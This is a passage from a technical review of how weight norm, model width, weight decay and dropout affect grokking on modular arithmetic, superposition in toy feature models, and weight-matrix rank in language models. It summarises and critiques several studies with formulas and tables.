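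Truong and colleagues also argue that weight decay cannot reach the slow, high-norm states because it can only lower the norm. Their comparison runs used λ from 1 to 8, but in the λ sweep described earlier, networks with λ = 0.3 generalised at almost exactly the norm in the third row, so weaker decay can reach at least some of these norms. For low norms, Truong and colleagues found that the clamp sped up generalisation no more than stronger weight decay did.

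### Short training runs and one-off changes

At α = 0.001, no seed clamped at 1.30 generalised within 20,000 steps, so Truong and colleagues concluded in an earlier report that a high norm prevents generalisation. But most of these seeds had generalised by step 30,000. This mistake is easy to make because the delay grows exponentially with the norm, so a moderate increase in the norm can push every run past the step limit. The frozen networks that did not generalise in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* may have been slow for the same reason.

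Longer runs do not settle what happens at the highest norms, however. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) repeated two clamped settings in 64-bit precision. At 1.15 times the natural norm, the medians were similar, at about 12,750 steps in 32-bit and 12,160 in 64-bit precision. At 1.25 times, softmax collapse affected 31% of cases in 32-bit precision, and those networks generalised after about 25,000 steps. The 64-bit networks had not generalised by step 60,000.

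Rounding errors apparently made generalisation faster here, whereas Prieto and colleagues found that they stopped it. This difference is unexplained, and it casts doubt on the figure for 1.30 in the table and on the finding that the delay grows more slowly than the exponential at very high norms. The evidence for a delay is good up to about 1.15, but a norm far above the natural value might prevent generalisation rather than just delay it.

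The duration of the change also matters. Truong and colleagues rescaled the norm once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its natural value, then let training continue freely. The time to generalise stayed within about 15% of normal. Holding the norm at values across the narrower range from 0.90 to 1.15 changed the time more than sevenfold. After a single change, gradients and weight decay return the norm to its usual path, so the network spends little time at the new value.

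Networks that began with a low norm also returned to their usual timing. The norm control of Minegishi and colleagues is therefore weak, because scaling a network's initial weights would probably have little effect even if keeping the norm low throughout training sped up generalisation considerably.

### LayerNorm and a norm that is too low

The effect of the norm also depends on the architecture. In a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm, where the scale of most weights has little influence on the output, clamping the norm of any one group of weights had a weak effect. Even for the final matrix, which sets the size of the logits, a higher norm at most roughly doubled the time to generalisation.

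When Truong and colleagues removed LayerNorm, the strong delay returned. The median time to generalise was 718 steps at 0.85 times the natural norm, 6,608 at 1.00 and 73,966 at 1.15. Each increase of 15% of the natural norm slowed generalisation about tenfold, compared with about threefold in the MLP. The norm probably matters because it sets the scale of the logits. Larger logits push the predicted probabilities of the correct training answers close to 1, which leaves little gradient for learning a better solution.

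Clamping the weights at 0.85 times their natural norm sped up generalisation on the larger tasks but hindered it on addition modulo 31. There, the network memorised its training pairs, but test accuracy rose only slowly and the network did not generalise within the time allowed. Truong and colleagues suggest that the network needs a minimum norm to form the general solution.

This resembles a true shortage of norm rather than parameters, since the same network generalised at a higher norm. The small dataset, with only 961 pairs modulo 31, could also explain the result. According to Varma and colleagues, memorising a small dataset can take less norm than computing the answers, so a tight limit on the norm would favour memorisation. Longer training would show whether the network was only slow to generalise, and repeating the clamp with more training pairs or a wider network would help separate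 the two explanations.

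## Grokking experiments that vary model width

Song and Ye trained transformers of different widths on modular arithmetic, keeping the training procedure the same. Many of the networks generalised without delay even though they had enough capacity to memorise their training set, so a shortage of parameters does not explain why they computed the arithmetic instead of memorising it. Song and Ye argue that the outcome depends on which solution training reaches first. Both width and weight decay affect which one it reaches first.

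### How many parameters memorisation needs

Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on division modulo a prime p, at widths from 10 to 1,000. The main runs covered ten primes from 97 to 139 and used half of all pairs for training. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001, λ = 1 and 20% dropout, with ten seeds per width and at most 5,000 epochs.

There are p(p − 1) valid pairs, because nothing can be divided by zero. The network chooses its answer from p + 2 symbols, which are the p numbers and the signs for division and equality. If the answers had no pattern, the number of bits in the training set would be

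K = ½ p(p − 1) log₂(p + 2)

For p = 113, this is 6,328 pairs at about 6.85 bits each, or roughly 43,300 bits. At the measured capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,200 parameters to store them. A network of width d has

P = 32d² + (2p + 9)d

parameters, so the memorisation threshold for p = 113 is at a width of about 38.

The 0.785 figure is an effective capacity, since Song and Ye measured it with weight decay and dropout switched on. In the first version of their paper, *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, they reported 2.16 bits per parameter with dropout off, which would put the threshold near 20,100 parameters. If dropout caused the whole difference, it reduced capacity by almost two thirds without changing the parameter count, but other details of the measurement may also have changed between the versions.

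Capacity grows with model size on this kind of task. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, gave random labels to all 12,769 pairs of a modular task. Larger models memorised more of the pairs, and the results varied little between seeds.

### Three outcomes as width grows

The smallest networks fit neither the training pairs nor the test pairs. Somewhat larger ones reach high accuracy on both at the same time, and networks above a certain size grok. Song and Ye measure the delay from 99% training accuracy to 98% test accuracy, and count it as zero if test accuracy reaches its threshold first. The onset of grokking is the smallest size at which every seed shows a delay.

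For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that succeeded were below the memorisation threshold, so the rule for division evidently takes fewer parameters than a list of the answers. A shortage of parameters may have forced these networks to find the rule, but a shortage was not necessary for generalising at once. The power law that Song and Ye fitted to their onsets gives an onset of about 140,000 parameters for p = 113, two and a half times the threshold, and networks between those two sizes also generalised at once.

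The threshold probably overstates what these networks can memorise in practice. Song and Ye trained networks of several widths on 6,328 random labels, with two seeds each and the usual weight decay and dropout:

| Width | Parameters | Share of capacity needed | Epochs to fit 99% of random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91,750 | 60% | not within 30,000 |
| 52 | 98,748 | 56% | not within 30,000 |
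| 56 | 113,512 | 49% | 10,416 and 11,724 |
| 64 | 146,112 | 38% | 814 on average |
| 216 | 1,543,752 | 4% | 17 on average |

For p = 113, then, only networks in a narrow range of sizes below the onset could demonstrably memorise the whole training set. Larger primes give better evidence. At p = 197 the training answers contain about 147,000 bits, and the widest of the 18 networks, with ten million parameters, could store more than 50 times as many. Yet no width showed a delay in all ten seeds. The delay could be measured in 177 runs, and it was zero in 146 of them and one to six epochs in the rest.

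The zero delays are partly a result of how accuracy was measured. Song and Ye recorded training accuracy during the training steps, apparently with dropout active, which lowers accuracy and can hide small delays. Even where grokking occurs in this set-up, it is brief. In one network of width 128 at p = 113, measured with dropout off, training accuracy reached 99% by epoch 55 and test accuracy did so by epoch 95.

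### Memorisation speed and generalisation speed

Song and Ye propose that grokking begins at the network size where memorisation becomes faster than generalisation. The memorisation time, T_mem, is the number of epochs a network needs to fit random labels with the same number of bits as the division task. The generalisation time, T_gen, is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% test accuracy on division.

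Let q = K/(0.785P) be the share of a network's capacity that the training answers would fill. The fitted laws are approximately

T_gen ∝ p^(−0.45) P^(−1.11)

T_mem ∝ e^(15.5q)

Doubling the parameters always cuts T_gen by a factor of about 2.2, but its effect on T_mem depends on how full the network is (q). Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.25 makes memorisation about 48 times faster, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 makes it only about twice as fast. Small networks are therefore slow to memorise, and memorisation catches up with generalisation as they grow.

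Song and Ye suggest that the exponential comes from interference between examples. Suppose each stored example blocks c of the P directions in which the weights can move. A randomly directed update then keeps, on average, a fraction 1 − c/P of its squared length. After n examples it keeps

(1 − c/P)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nc/P)

If training time is inversely proportional to what remains, it grows exponentially with n/P, which is proportional to q. Setting c = p + 1, one fewer than the number of possible answers, gives exponents between 11.6 and 15.4. These are close to the measured values of 11.1 and 15.5, which depend on the range of data fitted. However, Song and Ye made this comparison after seeing the data, and the directions that real examples block are not random. In a separate analysis, computing each gradient from the whole training set lowered the exponent from 17.6 to 7.2, so memorisation speed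 depends on noise in training as well as on storage.

Across the ten primes, the predicted and observed onsets had a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 means identical order. The observed onset was typically about 32% below the prediction. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a larger prime means more data, which raises almost any estimate of the required size, including the simple memorisation threshold. Comparing the prediction with that threshold is a harder test. The crossing of the two times predicted the onset better than the threshold did when Song and Ye varied the share of pairs used for training. They detected no improvement when they compared division with addition and with multiplication, though each comparison used only six cases.

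The comparison is also not fully independent, since Song and Ye compute T_gen and the delay from the same test-accuracy curves. A further difficulty is that, in the first version of the paper, many networks with six or more layers showed delayed generalisation even though they took longer to memorise random labels than to generalise on division. The time to memorise random labels may be a poor estimate of the time to memorise the division training pairs, because regularities in the division table could make those pairs easier to fit.

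### Primes at which no size groks consistently

The two fitted laws imply that grokking should disappear for primes above p ≈ 168 (uncertainty interval 149 to 193), where the laws no longer cross. Increasing P by 1% lowers T_gen by about 1.11% and T_mem by about 15.5q%, so generalisation speeds up more than memorisation once q falls below 0.072. If memorisation is not already faster than generalisation at that point, adding more parameters will not make it so. Larger primes make this more likely, because a network with the same q has more parameters and so generalises sooner.

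The results for p = 197 fit this prediction, but those for other primes above 168 do not. All ten seeds showed a delay at three widths for p = 173, and at one width each for p = 181 and p = 191. For p = 197, a width outside the original 18 produced delays of one or two epochs in eight of ten seeds. A separate study with five seeds per width found an onset for p = 197 at about 3.3 million parameters. An onset requires a delay in every seed, so it is easier to find with fewer seeds.

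Song and Ye also measured the two times directly at six primes from 173 to 197. The averages crossed at all six, although the fitted laws predicted no crossing. The fits used networks with q of at least 0.22, so the predicted limit at 0.072 was an extrapolation. Consistent grokking seems to become rarer as the prime grows, but there is no good evidence for a sharp cut-off.

Reducing the amount of training data gave clearer support for the competition between speeds. With fewer training pairs there is less to memorise, so grokking should return at p = 197, and it did. It began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the pairs, about 210,000 with 30% and about 110,000 with 25%.

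### Width and weight decay together

Song and Ye repeated the width sweep at seven values of λ from 0 to 3, which comes close to a full grid of widths and regulariser strengths. The main gap is that the sweep does not show how many bits of capacity weight decay removes. The weight-decay appendix in the paper's first version mentions new capacity measurements at λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 but lists no separate results, and the current version does not remeasure capacity as λ changes.

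It does show that weight decay changes the speed of both memorisation and generalisation. In 400 runs at p = 113, the generalisation time T_gen was proportional to λ^(−0.51) between λ = 0.01 and 1, so a hundredfold increase in decay made generalisation about ten times faster. Theories of slow norm reduction predict a time proportional to 1/λ, which would have fallen a hundredfold. Normalisation may explain the difference. In a small quadratic network, Song and Ye measured an exponent of −0.94 without normalisation and −0.45 with full normalisation. Decay in the transformer may therefore act partly through the effective learning rate. The exponent in the fitted law for memorisation time rises with λ, so under stronger decay that time depends more steeply on how full the network is.

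The first version reports how the onset compared with the predicted size at each λ:

| λ | Primes with a measured onset | Median onset ÷ predicted size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 6 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 6 of 6 | 0.27 |
| 0.03 | 5 of 6 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 6 of 6 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 6 of 6 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 11 of 11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 2.4 |

At λ = 1, all the onsets were below a million parameters. At λ = 3, four of the six primes still had no onset at 2.2 million, the largest size in that sweep. Stronger decay thus appears to extend the range of model sizes that generalise without first memorising. The boundary depends on both parameter count and regularisation. The ratios are provisional because Song and Ye later adopted stricter rules for locating an onset.

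The grid provides limited evidence about effective capacity for two reasons. Dropout stayed at 20% throughout, so even the networks at λ = 0 had an explicit regulariser. The experiment also measured the delay rather than the compactness of the solution. Song and Ye examined compactness only at width 128 and λ = 1, in ten networks trained on p = 97 or 113. Accuracy depended mostly on between four and nine of the 48 or 56 frequencies in the output matrix. Removing them cut median accuracy from 99.5% to 53.4%, while keeping only those frequencies left it at 94.0%. Counting them at every width and λ would test directly whether parameter count or weight decay keeps their number low.

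*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* also varies width and decay, in 384 configurations of MLPs with two hidden layers. The time to generalise was proportional to

width^(−0.27) × data^(−2.04) × (learning rate)^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

Doubling the width made generalisation only about 1.2 times faster, compared with 1.6 times for doubling λ and four times for doubling the data. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation, or 82% with interaction terms, so the effect of one setting depends to some extent on the others. Width matters far less here than in Song and Ye's transformers, where doubling it roughly quadruples the parameter count and cuts T_gen by a factor of more than four.

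### Limits that extra hidden units cannot remove

Adding parameters increases what a network can represent only if they are in the right place. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, studied networks in which extra hidden units make no difference. The inputs a and b become points on a circle in the complex plane, x = ω^a and y = ω^b, where ω = e^(2πi/p). Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of x and y and raises it to a fixed power k, which is called a holomorphic activation. For k = 2 and weights u and v, a unit computes

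(ux + vy)² = u²x² + 2uvxy + v²y²

At any width, the network's output is a mixture of x², xy and y², which correspond to 2a, a + b and 2b. It can learn a + b but not a + 2b, which requires k = 3. Kam and colleagues proved that on a task outside this set, the training loss almost always stays above a positive minimum that does not depend on width, so the network cannot even memorise the training pairs.

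This criterion correctly predicted the outcome of 584 out of 585 runs on 39 tasks modulo 97, and the one exception succeeded with longer training. The failed runs would not succeed with more hidden units or less weight decay. Varying only width and λ would therefore suggest that neither width nor weight decay limited these runs, although they failed because of the architecture's nominal capacity.

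Adding a small number of parameters elsewhere did help. When Kam and colleagues replaced the fixed inputs with two trainable tables of 97 complex numbers, the networks learned 38 of the 39 tasks at every k from 2 to 6. They still could not learn multiplication, because its table of answers has rank 97 and the network's output has rank at most k + 1.

Kam and colleagues also narrowed an ordinary ReLU network by adding a linear bottleneck after its input layer. They trained it on addition modulo 97 for up to 50,000 steps at λ = 1, with three seeds at each size.

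| Bottleneck width | Outcome | Median delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | did not memorise | – |
| 4 or 8 | memorised only | – |
| 16 | grokked | 15,000 |
| 32 | grokked | 7,250 |
| 64 | grokked | 5,500 |
| 128 | grokked | 5,250 |

The network did not generalise immediately at any bottleneck width. At widths 4 and 8 the bottleneck led to memorisation instead of a compact rule, the opposite of what the shortage explanation predicts. This may be because the rest of the network kept its parameters and could still store answers, while the bottleneck had too few directions for the circular algorithm. The network studied by Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies, which need ten directions and would fit into a bottleneck of width 16 but not 8. However, fewer frequencies might be enough, and the rising delays suggest that the narrower networks could also have been slow to generalise. Kam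 and colleagues did not vary λ in this experiment, so it does not show whether weaker weight decay would have helped.

### What else changes with width

A width sweep does not isolate storage, because width also changes how a network trains. In Song and Ye's random-label runs, networks of width 216 memorised 48 times as fast as those of width 64 at a learning rate of 0.001. At 0.0003, the narrower networks learned faster and the wider ones more slowly, and the ratio fell to 13. Much of the apparent advantage of width therefore came from a learning rate that suited the wider networks better, although each average is over only two seeds.

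The initial weights also affect the onset. In the first version, Song and Ye multiplied all of them by 0.5, 1 or 2 and left everything else unchanged. The median onset was at about the predicted size with a multiplier of 0.5, at 70% of that size with 1, and at 51% with 2. A wider network starts with more weights and usually a different total norm, so part of a width effect may come from the starting point of training. The main sweep also kept λ = 1 at every width, so the effect of weight decay may have varied between widths.

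## Small feature models that vary width and regularisation together

In a small feature model, researchers choose the features themselves, so they can count the ones the network keeps as its width and regularisation change. In the grokking experiments, they had to infer a network's features from its weights. A narrow layer makes sparse features overlap, weight decay removes rare features, and dropout spreads each feature across several units.

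### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained an autoencoder that compresses n feature values x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore them:

x′ = ReLU(WWᵀx + b)

Row Wᵢ of the matrix W is the vector for feature i, and b holds a constant offset for each feature. The model is the autoencoder from the earlier worked example, except that it has offsets and its vectors can overlap.

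The result depends on how sparse the features are, meaning how often they are zero. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. A network trained on sparse features kept more than two by letting their vectors overlap.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The features have the vectors +1 and −1, so the network stores x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is active, the sign shows which, and the ReLU removes the negative output for the other. If both are active at equal strength, they cancel and the network loses both. When each feature independently has the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, sharing the dimension gives an expected squared error of 2p², while storing only one feature gives p. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05.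 Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half.

Weight decay affects this case differently from a lack of room, because it penalises a vector's length regardless of its direction. Suppose the two features never occur together, so sharing a dimension causes no error, and feature i occurs with probability qᵢ. By the same calculation as in the worked example, an L2 penalty of λ times the squared norm gives its vector a squared length of 1 − λ/(2qᵢ), or zero if that is negative. With q₁ = 0.1, q₂ = 0.02 and λ = 0.05, the first feature's vector has a squared length of 0.75 and the second's falls to zero. There was room for the second feature in the same dimension, but it occurs too rarely for the reduction in error to outweigh the penalty.

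### Capacity per feature

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure the fraction of a dimension that feature i takes up, which they call its capacity:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum covers all features, including i. A feature whose vector is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and one with no vector has a capacity of 0. Two opposite vectors of equal length have a capacity of 1/2 each, three vectors at 120 degrees have 2/3 each, and five in a regular pentagon have 2/5 each. Trained toy models often settle into these arrangements. In each, the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, which Scherlis and colleagues proved is the maximum.

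They also worked out how the best network divides its dimensions between features. If more capacity always lowers the loss, the network uses all of its dimensions. It then divides capacity among features that share a dimension so that giving any one of them slightly more would lower the loss by the same amount.

Their main example is a network that has to output Σᵢvᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Let k be the average of xᵢ⁴ for features with mean 0 and variance 1. It is 3 for a normal distribution and larger for sparse features. For k above 3, the best capacities are

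Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/μ − 2] / (k − 3)

cut off at 0 and 1, with μ chosen so that the capacities add up to m. Take k = 11 and four features with importances 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. In two dimensions μ is 1 and the capacities are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the most important feature has a dimension to itself, the next two share one, and the network drops the last. A third dimension gives the two middle features one each, but the last is still missing. If k is 3 or less, no features share, and each gets a whole dimension or nothing.

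This calculation includes no penalty on the weights, so the missing features are lost to the shortage of dimensions alone.

### Weight decay from −1 to 1

Liu and colleagues varied width and weight decay together in the toy model. Their main grid uses 1,000 features, six widths from 10 to 100, and ten values of λ evenly spaced from −1 to 1. Feature i occurs with probability proportional to i^(−c), and they repeated the grid for 17 values of c between 0 and 2. Each input has one active feature on average. They count a feature as represented if its vector is longer than 1/2, which is a natural cut-off at positive λ because most lengths there are close to 0 or 1.

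As λ rose, the share of features represented fell from nearly all to about m/n, or one feature per dimension. The features lost were mostly the rare ones. Positive weight decay therefore reduces superposition, whereas a narrow layer with sparse features encourages it, so a strongly regularised network does not simply behave like a narrower one.

At λ near 0.5, the networks came closest to storing the m most frequent features without overlap. Weaker decay sometimes left overlap, and stronger decay removed features the network had room for. When frequencies fell steeply (c above 1) and λ was close to 1, the number of features could be smaller than the width, and in some cases it did not rise as the network got wider. In those cases the feature count is regularisation-limited, because weaker decay raises it and extra width does not. Around λ = 0.5, the count changes with both width and λ, so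 it is neither purely width-limited nor purely regularisation-limited.

The negative values of λ need care. They do not simply reverse the sign of ordinary weight decay, which would make every vector grow without limit. Liu and colleagues use a different rule, with α again for the learning rate:

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + α|λ|(1/‖Wᵢ‖ − 1)Wᵢ

Each vector's length moves toward 1 at a rate proportional to its distance from 1. This is itself a form of regularisation, so a run at λ = −1 is not equivalent to a run without weight decay.

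The right control is λ = 0, but the ten values don't include it, and the nearest are about −0.11 and 0.11. Even these have a large effect over a whole run. With the learning rates that Liu and colleagues used, λ = 0.11 would shrink a vector with no gradient by a factor of more than 10,000, while λ = −0.11 would bring its length to almost exactly 1. The sign of λ could therefore matter more than the data for very rare features. At c = 2, the rarest feature appears only about 25 times in the 41 million inputs of a run, so at negative λ most of its vector's length probably comes from the growth rule.

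The grid shows that the optimiser can push the network into or out of superposition at a fixed width, but it does not measure how many features ordinary weight decay removes compared with no decay. Sparse features overlapped in the original toy model without a growth rule, so the feature count at λ = 0 would probably lie between those on the two sides of the grid.

### How the error falls with width

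The two regimes also respond differently to extra width. If the network stores some features perfectly and drops the rest, its expected squared error comes entirely from the dropped ones:

error = (4/3) Σ pᵢ, summed over the dropped features

Here pᵢ is the probability of feature i, and 4/3 is the mean square of its value when it is active. Measured errors at positive λ agreed closely with this formula. For 1,000 features with c = 1, the formula gives an error of 0.53 if a network of width 50 stores the 50 most frequent features, and 0.41 if a network of width 100 stores the 100 most frequent. Doubling the width here lowers the error by only 23%. When c is above 1 and there are far more features than dimensions, the error is proportional to m^(−(c−1)). The error follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

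When the network represents all the features, the error comes from overlap instead. The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, so in m dimensions they average 1/m. The squared overlap between two unit vectors in random directions therefore averages 1/m, and doubling the width halves the error. Liu and colleagues checked this with 10,240 features, widths from 8 to 1,024 and λ = −1. The error was proportional to m to a power between −0.89 and −1.01 for three quite different frequency distributions. For steeper power laws, with c above about 1.5, it fell faster, roughly as m^(−2(c−1)).

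At the same width, networks with more superposition had lower errors. Each training step used new inputs, so weight decay had no overfitting to prevent, and removing features only made the reconstruction worse.

The network may be unable to recover a feature even if its vector is longer than 1/2. Only about m²/2 vectors can all keep their overlaps close to the minimum, which is about 50 of the 1,000 features at width 10. The others crowd together, and some point in almost the same direction. Shi and colleagues call this superposition only if a decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy, and by that standard the count at negative λ is probably too high.

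### Telling the two limits apart in a trained network

The capacity formula offers a way to distinguish the effects of width and weight decay:

| Network | Rare features | Remaining vectors | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, sparse features | mostly kept | overlap | about m |
| Narrow, dense features | dropped | perpendicular | about m |
| Strong weight decay | dropped | perpendicular | can be below m |

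Unused dimensions are the clearest sign that weight decay is limiting the network, because a network short of dimensions would fill them. The capacity calculation has to leave out very short vectors because capacity does not depend on overall scale. A vector that decay has shrunk to a millionth of its length still has a capacity of 1 if nothing overlaps it.

In most networks, the features aren't known in advance. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many there are by training a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations. The autoencoder is a wider network that reconstructs each activation from a few components out of a large set. They calculate the number of effective features, F, using the formula for effective rank, but replace each singular value's share with each component's share of the total activity. In 100 toy models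 that compressed 20 features into five units, the estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with a count taken directly from the weights.

Bereska and colleagues used the measure on small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence. The reversal network needed about 12 effective features and the sorting network about 10. Performance held up as the researchers narrowed each network to that many dimensions. When they narrowed the networks further, the number of features fell and the networks stopped working, with no superposition, probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input. This matches the dense case in the table.

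Shi and colleagues describe later toy models in which features tend to occur together and help to reconstruct one another. In those models, a narrow layer and weight decay each produced clusters and rings of related features, so the arrangement of the feature vectors may not be enough to tell which of the two caused it.

### Dropout and redundancy

Dropout limits a network by making its units unreliable. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat it as noise on a communication channel. Let C be the amount of information a layer can carry without dropout, and D the dropout rate. If the network stores everything only once, each layer loses a fraction D of what reaches it, and after N layers the amount left is

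C(1 − D)^N

If it stores information redundantly, later layers can repair the losses, and the network can carry about

C(1 − D)

through any number of layers. With a dropout rate of 20% and five layers, these are 33% and 80% of the original capacity.

The redundancy uses up units. Suppose each unit can hold one on-or-off feature, and the network copies each feature to r units. Dropout at rate D then deletes all the copies with probability D^r. Keeping this probability at 1% or less requires two copies at a dropout rate of 10% and seven at 50%, so a layer of 64 units could hold 32 features at the lower rate and nine at the higher. More efficient codes, which spread each feature over many units in combination with others, could approach 57 and 32 features, but the next layer would need more computation to decode them.

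Marshall and Kirchner found signs of such redundancy in convolutional autoencoders trained on images. After training with dropout, information about the input did not decay exponentially from layer to layer. At higher dropout rates, fewer directions accounted for most of the variation in the activations. These measurements show that the networks spread information across units, but not how many features the networks represent.

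Bereska and colleagues counted effective features while varying dropout and width together. They trained MLPs on three tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among four input bits is odd. The hidden layers had 16, 32, 64 or 128 units, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 90% in steps of ten percentage points. The number of effective features fell steadily as dropout rose, by up to 50%, and the decline was steeper in narrow networks than in wide ones.

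This interaction suggests that the narrow networks had too few reliable units. By Marshall and Kirchner's formula, 128 units at a dropout rate of 50% carry as much as 64 units without dropout. Extra width can therefore make up for dropout, but not for an L2 penalty in the same way, because widening the layer doesn't change the penalty on each feature's vector. Both width and regularisation thus limit the narrow networks under dropout, and either adding units or reducing dropout should restore features. The wide networks probably had units to spare, since three small tasks need few features.

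A more direct test would plot the number of features against width × (1 − D). If the number of features depends mainly on the number of reliable units, the results for all four widths should fall on roughly the same curve.

Bereska and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory. Accuracy fell along with the feature count, so some networks may have failed to learn the tasks rather than found a more compact solution. At a dropout rate of 90%, a layer of 16 units keeps 1.6 of them on average, and about 19% of the time it keeps none. The measure, F, can also fall without any feature disappearing. Ten equally active features give F = 10, but if one accounts for half of the activity and the other nine share the rest equally, F is 6.

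Width can even reverse the effect of a regulariser. Bereska and colleagues also used adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, with single-layer MLPs on images of handwritten digits. As the alterations grew stronger, networks with eight hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them, even when classifying all ten digits. The number of features was also more likely to fall on harder tasks. Testing a single width could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a regulariser removes features.

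### Neurons that share features despite spare room

Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic. Neurons can become polysemantic even when there is no shortage of them. One cause is the perpendicular but rotated directions mentioned earlier. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) identify another, which they call incidental polysemanticity. They trace it to chance in the initial weights, which regularisation or noise then reinforces.

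An earlier report of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in an autoencoder like the toy model, with at least as many neurons as features and no offsets. Each input contains exactly one feature. Training adds an L1 penalty of strength β on the hidden activations. Leaving aside interference between features, weight k of feature i changes in proportion to

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢₖ − β sign(Wᵢₖ)

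The first term is larger for larger weights, while the second has the same size for all of them. Weights above β/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow and the rest shrink. This threshold rises as the vector approaches length 1, until only one weight is left and a single neuron represents the feature. That neuron is usually the one that had the largest initial weight.

Two features have the same initial winner with probability 1/m. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them has to give the neuron up. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the ReLU removes the interference and both features can stay. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

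n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons at a width of 256 and four at a width of 4,096. At the smaller width, about 64 neurons would hold two features each and a similar number would hold none. Experiments over this range of widths agreed well with the formula.

A width sweep could easily give the false impression that the network was short of neurons. Even the narrowest network had a neuron for every feature, but the number of shared neurons still falls sixteenfold between these two widths. Capacity per feature can mislead in the same way, since two features with opposite weights on one neuron have a capacity of 1/2 each. Idle neurons are better evidence that there was no shortage. Training with several seeds would also help, because which features share a neuron is random.

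Removing the penalty also confounds the comparison, because nothing else in this model favours individual neurons over other directions. A feature's vector can then spread over many neurons, so the neurons may respond to even more features, although the vectors need not interfere.

Noise can replace the explicit penalty. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* reports that training on noisy inputs acts like extra loss terms that make neurons fire rarely, which would favour a single winner much as the explicit penalty does. Dropout can also produce polysemantic neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Each neuron then appears to hold more features, even though the network as a whole represents fewer.

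The model's main weakness is that two features never occur together. If they did, features with opposite weights on the same neuron would cancel, and the network would lose both. One reader of the report predicted that the effect would shrink or disappear if features occurred independently and often enough. The authors replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that co-occurrence needs testing.

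### Comparison with trained language models

Liu and colleagues compared their toy model with four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature and examined the matrix that turns the model's last hidden state into a score for every token. This matrix contains tens of thousands of token vectors, each with at most several thousand dimensions. None of the vectors had shrunk to zero, and their mean squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/m, so the matrix resembles the toy model in strong superposition.

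After subtracting a constant for each combination of model family and test dataset, Liu and colleagues also found that the remaining loss was proportional to m^(−0.91), close to the 1/m of the toy model. This is suggestive, but larger models also have more layers and differ in other ways. Shi and colleagues point out that a matching exponent does not establish that overlap causes the loss to fall. A stronger test would change the amount of overlap in a language model and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

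Positive weight decay removes superposition in the toy model, but language models usually train with it and their token vectors still overlap heavily. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss function may explain the difference. In the toy model, a rare feature's vector reduces the error only when the feature is present. A language model trained with cross-entropy also has to give each token a low score whenever it is unlikely, and a vector of zero cannot do that. Even a rare token's vector is therefore useful on most inputs, so weight decay is less likely to remove it.

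Other differences make it hard to apply the toy models' numbers to language models. The toy models have no attention and only store features, while a language model also computes new features from them. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that the original toy model covered only unlimited data and networks too small to fit it fully. Liu and colleagues' version also draws new data at every step, so neither version can show how weight decay affects a network that could memorise its training examples.

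The features inside a language model are unknown, and their measured number depends on the method used. Bereska and colleagues estimated that one early layer of Pythia-70M has more than ten times as many effective features as dimensions, which again suggests strong superposition. Liu and colleagues propose that smaller models could match larger ones if training encouraged superposition, possibly with less weight decay. But their evidence comes from models that were already trained, and they did not test the idea by varying weight decay in a language model.

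## Language models: rank, overfitting and the strength of weight decay

Nobody has a full list of the features inside a language model, so studies of weight decay in these models usually measure the rank of the weight matrices and the validation loss on held-out text. At the common default of λ = 0.1, recent models keep almost the full rank their architecture allows. Decay matters much more when a model trains on the same text many times. The best λ can then be about 30 times the default, and a large model trained at the default can do worse than a smaller one.

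### The rank of attention matrices

In theory, weight decay should lower the rank of the query–key product and the value–projection product in each head of an attention layer.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured this with pseudo-rank, the fraction of a matrix's singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 95% of their sum. A matrix with 100 singular values has a pseudo-rank of 0.95 if they are all equal and 0.10 if the ten largest make up 95% of the sum. In transformers with 125 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a text collection, the pseudo-rank of both products fell as the decay on the attention matrices rose. Even λ = 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with no decay.

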